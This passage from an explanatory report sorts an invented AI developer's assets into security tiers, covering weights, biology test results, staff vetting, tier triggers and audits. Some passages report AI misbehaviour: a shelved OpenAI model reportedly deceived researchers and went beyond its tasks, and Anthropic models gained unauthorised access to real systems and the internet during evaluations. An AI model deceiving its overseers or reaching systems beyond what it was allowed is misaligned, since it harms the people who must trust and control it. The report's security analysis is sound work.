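Everyone completes a detailed background form, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and referees. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

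Staff vetting grades have to match asset tiers, because a thief can recruit the least-vetted person with access. A technician who maintains Larkfield's backup servers may never open a weight file but could copy one, so the job needs the same grade as running the model. A manager who reads only a summary of the biology tests needs a lower grade than the testers. If Larkfield moved an asset up a tier without regrading the jobs that involve access to it, either staff not vetted for the new tier would keep their access or work would stop until the company had vetted them. Each entry in the asset list should include the lowest grade that allows access.

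The draft's grades and zones don't yet fit together well. Every machine on the SL5 network must be in a "Red Zone", a hardened area that only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. But SenL-5 is meant for people who look after weights. A researcher who used the wider network but never touched the weights would therefore need either SenL-5, the highest grade, or a constant escort.

This first version covers only measures that take years to arrange, and Thiergart and colleagues list many open questions. They are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between sites can withstand attack by a state. They have not decided how much data may leave an enclave, or whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also ask how to screen people who are not US citizens, and whether privacy laws in California and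 Illinois would make the monitoring unworkable. Each developer chooses its own covered models, so Larkfield can't use the draft to determine which of its models belong in the top tier.

### The twelve assets in four tiers

The table assumes that Larkfield wants to protect its most dangerous assets from ordinary state operations and most of the others from criminals, insiders or opportunists. The harm and uplift scores are for theft and already include the replaceability ceiling. Scores not given earlier are assumptions about this invented company.

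| Asset | Harm | Uplift | Replaceability | Reason | Tier | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | 4 | 3 | 1 for harm, 2 for uplift | Both | Critical | SL4 |
| Detailed results of biology tests | 4 | 0 | 1 | Safety | Critical | ISL4 |
| Deployed flagship | 3 | 3 | 2 | Both | Highly Sensitive | SL3 |
| Flagship without refusals | 3 | 3 | 2 | Both | Highly Sensitive | SL3 |
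| Training codebase | Disputed | 3 | 1 | Commercial, safety disputed | Highly Sensitive | ISL3 |
| Unpublished reinforcement-learning technique | Disputed | 2 to 3 | 1 | Commercial, safety disputed | Highly Sensitive | ISL3 |
| Small distilled model | 2 | 2 | 2 | Both | Sensitive | SL2 |
| Two-year-old flagship | 1 | 1 | 3 | Legal duty | Sensitive | SL2, plus protection from insiders |
| Expert-written training tasks | 0 | 2 | 2 | Commercial | Sensitive | ISL2 |
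| Next year's compute and release plan | 0 | 2 | 1 | Commercial | Sensitive | ISL2 |
| App's client code | 0 | 2 | 2 | Commercial | Basic | ISL1, plus strict control of changes |
| Draft safety paper | 0 | 1 | 2 | Neither | Basic | ISL1 |

The unreleased model has two replaceability scores because different people would want it for different purposes. A strong rival could match it in about four months, which caps the model's uplift score at 3. A terrorist group couldn't build it and might have to wait most of a year for a downloadable equivalent, so the model's harm score stays at 4. Larkfield lists the dangerous training tasks and the plan's pages on training sites separately, so the entries for the training tasks and the plan don't include them.

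The client code is in a lower tier than its uplift score suggests, because every customer's phone already has a copy.

### The small distilled model

By default, the distilled model would share the flagship's tier. Suppose testers find that it could help a criminal commit fraud but not shut down a hospital's network, even after they fine-tune it for hacking. Its harm score then falls from 3 to 2, and it moves to Sensitive. The test must include fine-tuning because a thief could also fine-tune the model.

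One argument for keeping a small model in the stricter tier is that it is easy to steal. If it has 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, the file is 4 gigabytes. A thief who could sneak out 10 gigabytes a day would need less than ten hours to steal it, compared with 200 days for a two-terabyte model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that limiting outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

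The small file means Larkfield needs other defences, such as encryption and a short list of machines that may load the model, but it doesn't make the theft more harmful. Sensitive is therefore the right tier, and the model could drop to Basic if a free model nearly matched it.

### The two-year-old flagship

Judged on scores alone, the old flagship would belong in Basic, provided free models nearly match it at hacking and biology as well as overall. But if Larkfield has signed the EU's Code of Practice and its security commitment still covers the old model, the company needs defences against insiders, which neither Basic protection nor SL2 provides.

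Larkfield could delete every copy it no longer needs, including those at partner companies, and keep one offline copy in the Sensitive tier, with at least two people required to open it. Few people still use the model, so the extra protection would be a small burden. If nobody needs the model, deleting the last copy would be even less of a burden.

### The draft safety paper

The draft paper belongs in Basic because of what it contains, although some of its authors work with Critical material. A cautious manager might put it in Critical for that reason, but this would stop most colleagues from checking the paper, and Larkfield plans to publish it anyway.

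The greater danger is that an early draft or a data file contains something from a higher tier, such as a full biology answer. Labels on folders won't necessarily prevent this. In Microsoft's own system, as the company described it, a "Highly Confidential" label on a shared workspace did not carry over to the documents inside. Someone cleared for the biology results should therefore check the manuscript and its data before they go into Basic. Any version with a restricted passage stays in that passage's tier until the authors remove the passage.

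### If Larkfield fears different attackers

The harm an asset could do doesn't depend on which thief Larkfield fears most, but the target security level does.

| Assets | Only criminals and insiders | Ordinary state operations as well | A top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model and biology results | SL3 or ISL3 | SL4 or ISL4 | SL5 or ISL5 |
| Deployed flagship and version without refusals | SL3 | SL3 | SL4 |
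| Technique and training codebase | ISL2, or ISL3 if a rival might buy them | ISL3 | ISL4 |
| Other assets | As in the main table | As in the main table | Mostly unchanged |

If Larkfield fears only criminals and insiders, its top two tiers have the same target level and it could merge them. It might still keep them separate so that fewer people can read the biology answers. The technique could drop to ISL2 unless a criminal gang is likely to find a buyer for it.

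Planning for a top state service as an attacker changes the upper half of the list much more than the lower half. Such a service would have little need to steal training tasks that it could commission for about $8 million. But it might want the separate pages that show where Larkfield trains its models, so Larkfield should raise those pages to ISL4.

In the state scenario, the two Critical assets need SL5, a standard that no developer can yet meet. The SL5 Task Force writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it aims to let American developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft standard sets 2028 or 2029 as the date for having that option. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, the group planned to build a prototype data centre with frontier developers in 2026. The task force expects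 that, without a change of course, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

Labeling the model "SL5" in the table won't solve this, but Larkfield can keep fewer copies of it, take it off any system connected to the internet, and postpone training a more dangerous one. Larkfield would also have to start early on buildings, vetting and chips with the right security features, which take chipmakers years to design.

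### Who loses access and what slows down

Strictly protecting the unreleased model's weights would mainly affect engineers who now copy the weights to their own machines and researchers who examine the model interactively.

Protecting the technique is more disruptive. At ISL3, staff outside the group of 40 would have to rely on summaries. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose disconnecting the machines used for this work from outside networks and allowing remote work only from approved fixed locations. The company would review what staff publish. Staff would also have to take holidays and rotate duties, so that colleagues could notice anything odd while the usual person was away.

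Outside testers can lose access too. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. Larkfield should therefore arrange a secure way for outsiders to test the unreleased model before it closes the Critical tier to everyone else.

The experts in RAND's 2026 study largely agreed on the measures for ISL1 and ISL2, and on the importance of compartments and staff vetting. Measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture were "highly controversial", mainly because the experts disagreed about whether the benefit justified the harm in a particular company. They did not estimate lost output, so the study has no figures that could settle the disagreement. A developer could collect some figures of its own by having one team work under the stricter rules for a month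 and comparing its progress with the month before.

### When a tier costs more than it protects

For an asset with a purely commercial value, a developer can measure both the cost and the benefit of a stricter tier in months. The tier is worthwhile if it slows the company by less than this:

Break-even slowdown = reduction in yearly chance of theft × months of lead at stake ÷ 12

Suppose stealing the technique would save a rival two months, and moving it from ISL3 to ISL4 would cut the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%. The move would protect an expected 0.3 months of lead a year (0.15 × 2), so the break-even slowdown is 2.5% (0.3 ÷ 12). If the stricter rules slowed Larkfield's research by 5%, it would lose 0.6 months a year, so the technique should stay at ISL3.

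If a top state intelligence service were trying to steal the technique, the chance of theft might be 60% at ISL3 and 20% at ISL4. The break-even slowdown would then rise to 6.7%, and ISL4 would be worth the disruption.

All these probabilities are guesses, and the formula leaves out a lot. A thief can use a stolen technique in several models, which is a reason to protect it more. But a slowdown sets Larkfield back against every competitor, while a theft may help only one, which is a reason to protect it less.

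Larkfield may also be able to keep a tier but reduce the slowdown it causes. If only ten of the 40 people had to work under ISL4, and the overall slowdown fell in proportion, it would be 1.25%, which is below the original break-even point. Larkfield can't limit the current technique to ten people, because all 40 already know it, but it could limit the next one by deciding on the tier before the discoverers tell their colleagues.

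Moving an asset to a higher tier can also add little protection. Larkfield could easily move the version of its flagship model without refusals to Critical, since only a few testers use it. But a capable thief would then steal the ordinary flagship from Highly Sensitive and remove its refusals, so the move would hinder only thieves who couldn't do that.

The formula doesn't work for the biology results or the unreleased model, because it counts only the company's own losses. Larkfield can't justify a risk of mass deaths with a faster research schedule. If the Critical tier is too expensive for one of these assets, the company can delete the asset, keep less of it or delay creating the next one, but it should not move the asset to a cheaper tier.

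## Moving assets between tiers and checking that the scheme works

Larkfield's twelve placements will go out of date, partly because the two reasons for protecting an asset weaken at different rates. An asset's commercial value falls as rivals catch up, even if they keep their models private. The danger it poses to the public falls only when anyone can freely get the same dangerous ability, or when defences against it improve.

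### Two rates of fading

A model's weights can lose their commercial value within a year. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Most serious rivals would therefore gain little from stealing year-old weights.

The danger may last longer. The table gives an invented history of Larkfield's two-year-old flagship.

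| Months after launch | Situation | Uplift | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The flagship leads the market | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | The best-funded rivals have equally good closed models | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | Free models nearly match it overall and at hacking, but not at biology | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | Free models nearly match it at biology too | 1 | 1 |

The rivals' closed models did not lower the harm score, because a criminal couldn't download them. If Larkfield had based the flagship's tier on its commercial value, it would have relaxed the protection in month 12, eight months too early. After month 20, only the company's legal duty keeps the model out of the Basic tier.

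The full answers from the biology tests never had any commercial value. Their harm score stays at 4 until a free source offers the same help or defences improve. Suppose the answers cover ten steps in making a pathogen, and a free model later gives reliable help with nine of them. The answers could still supply the missing step, which may be the hardest, so they stay in Critical. A widely used vaccine might justify a lower score, but only for answers about the pathogen it protects against. Deleting the model that wrote the answers wouldn't justify a lower score, because a thief can use them without it.

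Other parts of the biology entry can move to a lower tier sooner. The headline score can drop to Basic once Larkfield publishes it, and the questions can move down when Larkfield retires the test, provided the questions themselves contain nothing dangerous.

### What moves an asset up or down

Larkfield needs to decide in advance which events prompt a move, who decides and how quickly. The deadlines below are suggestions.

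| Trigger | Example | Result | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test result | The distilled model can help criminals attack a hospital after all | Up | Any tester, provisionally | Same day |
| Better way of drawing out abilities | New agent software lets the flagship finish attacks it used to abandon | Up | Any tester, provisionally | Same day |
| New use inside the company | The flagship starts running most training experiments | Up | Security and safety managers | Before the use begins |
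| New attacker | A government warns that a state is targeting Larkfield | Same tier, higher target level | Head of security | Urgent measures within a day |
| Publication | The safety paper appears | Down | The paper's authors | Same day |
| Equal open-weight model | A free model matches the old flagship at every dangerous task | Down | The manager for each recorded reason | Within a month, after tests |
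| Expiry | The launch date passes | Down | Nobody, since the date is already set | Same day |

Moving an asset to a higher tier should be quick because a mistake causes only some inconvenience, and two scorers can correct it within a week. Mistakenly moving an asset to a lower tier may do permanent harm, since Larkfield can't take back copied weights. Business managers may therefore withdraw a commercial reason for protection, but only safety managers may withdraw a safety reason.

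If every downward move needs an argument, busy managers will leave assets where they are. An asset that is in its tier only for commercial reasons should therefore have an expiry date, after which it moves down unless someone renews the justification. An asset that is there for safety reasons should instead have a review date, and stay in its tier until someone shows that the danger has fallen.

Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. Thirty days is reasonable for a careful public document, but Larkfield should restrict access to a newly dangerous model on the day it learns of the danger.

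Developers can easily miss better ways of drawing out a model's abilities because the model itself hasn't changed. Google accepts that other groups may put far more effort into drawing out abilities than its own testers do, so it says evaluations need to be conservative. It checks new versions for significant gains after a post-training run, and may do the same for models behind the frontier. It also sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that may become dangerous before its next full assessment.

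Suppose Larkfield would move a model to Critical at 70% on a biology test, successive versions have gained about 3 points a month, and the next full assessment is six months away. Larkfield could set an alert threshold at 52% (70 − 6 × 3) and give any version that scored above that an early full assessment.

Scheduled reviews can catch what the triggers miss, but they can also come too often. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three to six months of accumulated improvements after the main training run, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also required an assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. At the fifteenfold yearly growth mentioned earlier, that also takes about six months, so six months is a sensible interval for Larkfield's full review.

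A growing workforce can also justify tighter access. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, partly because its workforce was growing.

When a model moves to a stricter tier, its fine-tuned and compressed versions should move with it immediately. They should not automatically follow it to a looser tier, because later training may have given one of them a dangerous capability. Larkfield also has to find the copies people made while the model was in the looser tier, since relabeling the original doesn't protect them.

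### Models that never reach the public

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

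A model withheld for safety reasons may still be worth stealing. A rival could try to train the bad behaviour out of a stolen copy and keep the abilities. A less careful thief might run the copy unchanged, without the monitoring that revealed the problem. If OpenAI kept the weights, the weights need a tier based on what the model can do. If two tiers seem to fit, the model's tendency to exceed instructions is a reason to choose the stricter one.

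Shelved models are easy to overlook because many safety procedures are tied to a launch. Google, for instance, schedules its main assessment of dangerous abilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment, although it also assesses some versions during development. A shelved model may never be deployed externally. It also has no customers or public benchmark scores, so outsiders can't tell the developer when a free model has caught up with it.

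Some unreleased models remain in daily use. Axios reported that Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. A model like this needs a protection tier from its first day of internal use. If Larkfield shelved a model that nobody was using, the company could keep one offline copy for research into what went wrong and set a date for deciding whether to delete it.

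### Preparing the tier before the asset exists

A developer has to prepare a model's tier before the model is finished, because late checkpoints are already worth stealing and some defences take months or years to arrange. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next main training run shows how much time a developer can lose by preparing late. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race this close. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead like Larkfield's.

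Six weeks may be long enough to remove unnecessary copies, shorten access lists and finish software controls that are already under way, but it isn't long enough to construct a hardened building or design a new chip. Larkfield should therefore work backwards from the planned start of training. If new storage takes five months and vetting takes three, it has to order the storage at least five months before training starts and begin vetting at least three months before.

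The same applies to everything the run will produce. Before testers ask a new model any biology questions, Larkfield should have an ISL4 location ready for the answers. Otherwise the most dangerous answers may end up in an ordinary test log that hundreds of engineers can search.

### Five ways to check the scheme

Checking the labels on a random sample of files can show how often staff choose the wrong tier. The checkers should judge each file before they see its label. Larkfield should sample every tier separately, because files wrongly placed in Basic leave secrets exposed, while files wrongly placed in Critical waste people's time.

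A store can contain many mislabeled files even if a sample from it has no errors. If 1% of files had the wrong label, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. In a store of a million files, that 1% would be 10,000 files. Sampling is also almost useless for finding one stray copy of the biology answers.

Finding rare failures takes a targeted search. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four cybersecurity tests that had let a model onto the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four. Larkfield could search its lower tiers for weight files, distinctive phrases from the biology answers and code from the reinforcement-learning technique. This will miss photographs, paraphrases and anything a researcher remembers.

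The search should also cover files that anyone can open without a password. In March 2026, two security researchers found nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic files in a publicly accessible store, according to RoboRhythms' *Anthropic Built an AI They're Afraid to Ship. That Should Concern You*, a blog post that credits Fortune with the story. The files included draft marketing announcements of Claude Mythos, which was then unreleased. The drafts described the model as the company's most capable yet, according to Curry's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (2026). Protecting the weights would not have kept the model secret, because the leak came from marketing drafts.

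Counting exceptions shows where the rules don't fit the work. If 15 of the 40 people who use the reinforcement-learning technique are exempt from the same ISL3 rule, Larkfield should change either the rule or their jobs. A count of zero may mean that everyone complies, or that people have stopped asking for exceptions. The count also leaves out unrecorded exceptions, so Larkfield has to compare its register with how its systems are set up.

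Test intrusions, in which hired attackers try to reach a marked dummy file, can prove that a route into a tier exists, but not that there is none. A failed attempt by five professionals with two months and $200,000 is well short of RAND's OC3, and gives very little evidence about whether the tier would withstand an OC4 operation. Google tests its security infrastructure this way and uses the results to improve it, which is a more realistic aim than certifying a security level.

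Tests also need containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for evaluation, and a misconfigured outside test environment let the models reach the internet.

Outside review can catch mistakes that everyone inside the company shares, but its value depends on what the reviewers see. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report, and describes the work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expected different terms for later reviews.

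Anthropic also plans to commission a roughly yearly review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review will not cover outcomes, so a company could pass a similar one even if all its assets were in the wrong tier. The audits that Illinois will require may have a similar limitation. Larkfield could learn more by giving a reviewer 20 asset entries with the tiers removed, asking the reviewer to assign each a tier, and discussing any that differ from its own.

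### How well developers meet their own standards

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that developers sometimes fall short of their own standards, but it is too incomplete to show how often. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 and some were well below that range, and added that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. A company that allowed this would fail to meet one of RAND's sample measures for SL2. The later report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If that is right, Anthropic was about one level below what it recommends to the industry for automated research.

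Anthropic has disclosed several of its own failures. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks at that model's capability level, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". The biology filters that were off for 133 million contractor exchanges are a clearer failure. Constantin dates the gap from May 2025, the month in which Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard that includes such filters. Because the filters protect against misuse, the gap is little evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights.

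Public goals provide another kind of evidence. Anthropic reports that it met its April 2026 goal of launching ambitious security research. It says it chose two projects and started work on them, which fulfils the goal as written but doesn't show whether the weights are any safer.

Most of these examples come from Anthropic because it published them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not have to reveal much of this, and says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. A developer that publishes nothing may have a better record or a much worse one, so the number of known failures is a poor basis for ranking companies.

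### Signs that the tiers have stopped working

A top tier that keeps growing is one warning sign. Larkfield has two of its twelve assets in Critical. If it had eight there a year later, its models might have become more dangerous, or asset owners might have learned that a score of 4 brings attention and money. Larkfield can find out which by asking new scorers to assess the added assets without seeing the earlier scores.

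Another warning sign is a year in which no asset moves to a lower tier. Larkfield's release plan should drop to Basic in stages as its dates pass, and the safety paper should become public. If neither has happened, the expiry dates aren't working. Larkfield should also check whether any free model released that year matches one of its older models.

The most serious sign that the scheme isn't working is a label that barely changes who has access. If 300 people could open the training codebase before Larkfield marked it Highly Sensitive, and 295 still can, the label has added hardly any protection. Larkfield can detect this by comparing access lists from before and after each move, and by trying to open a few files in every tier from an account that should not have permission. If the same people can open everything in two tiers under the same rules, Larkfield should either remove access for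 those who don't need the stricter tier or merge the two.
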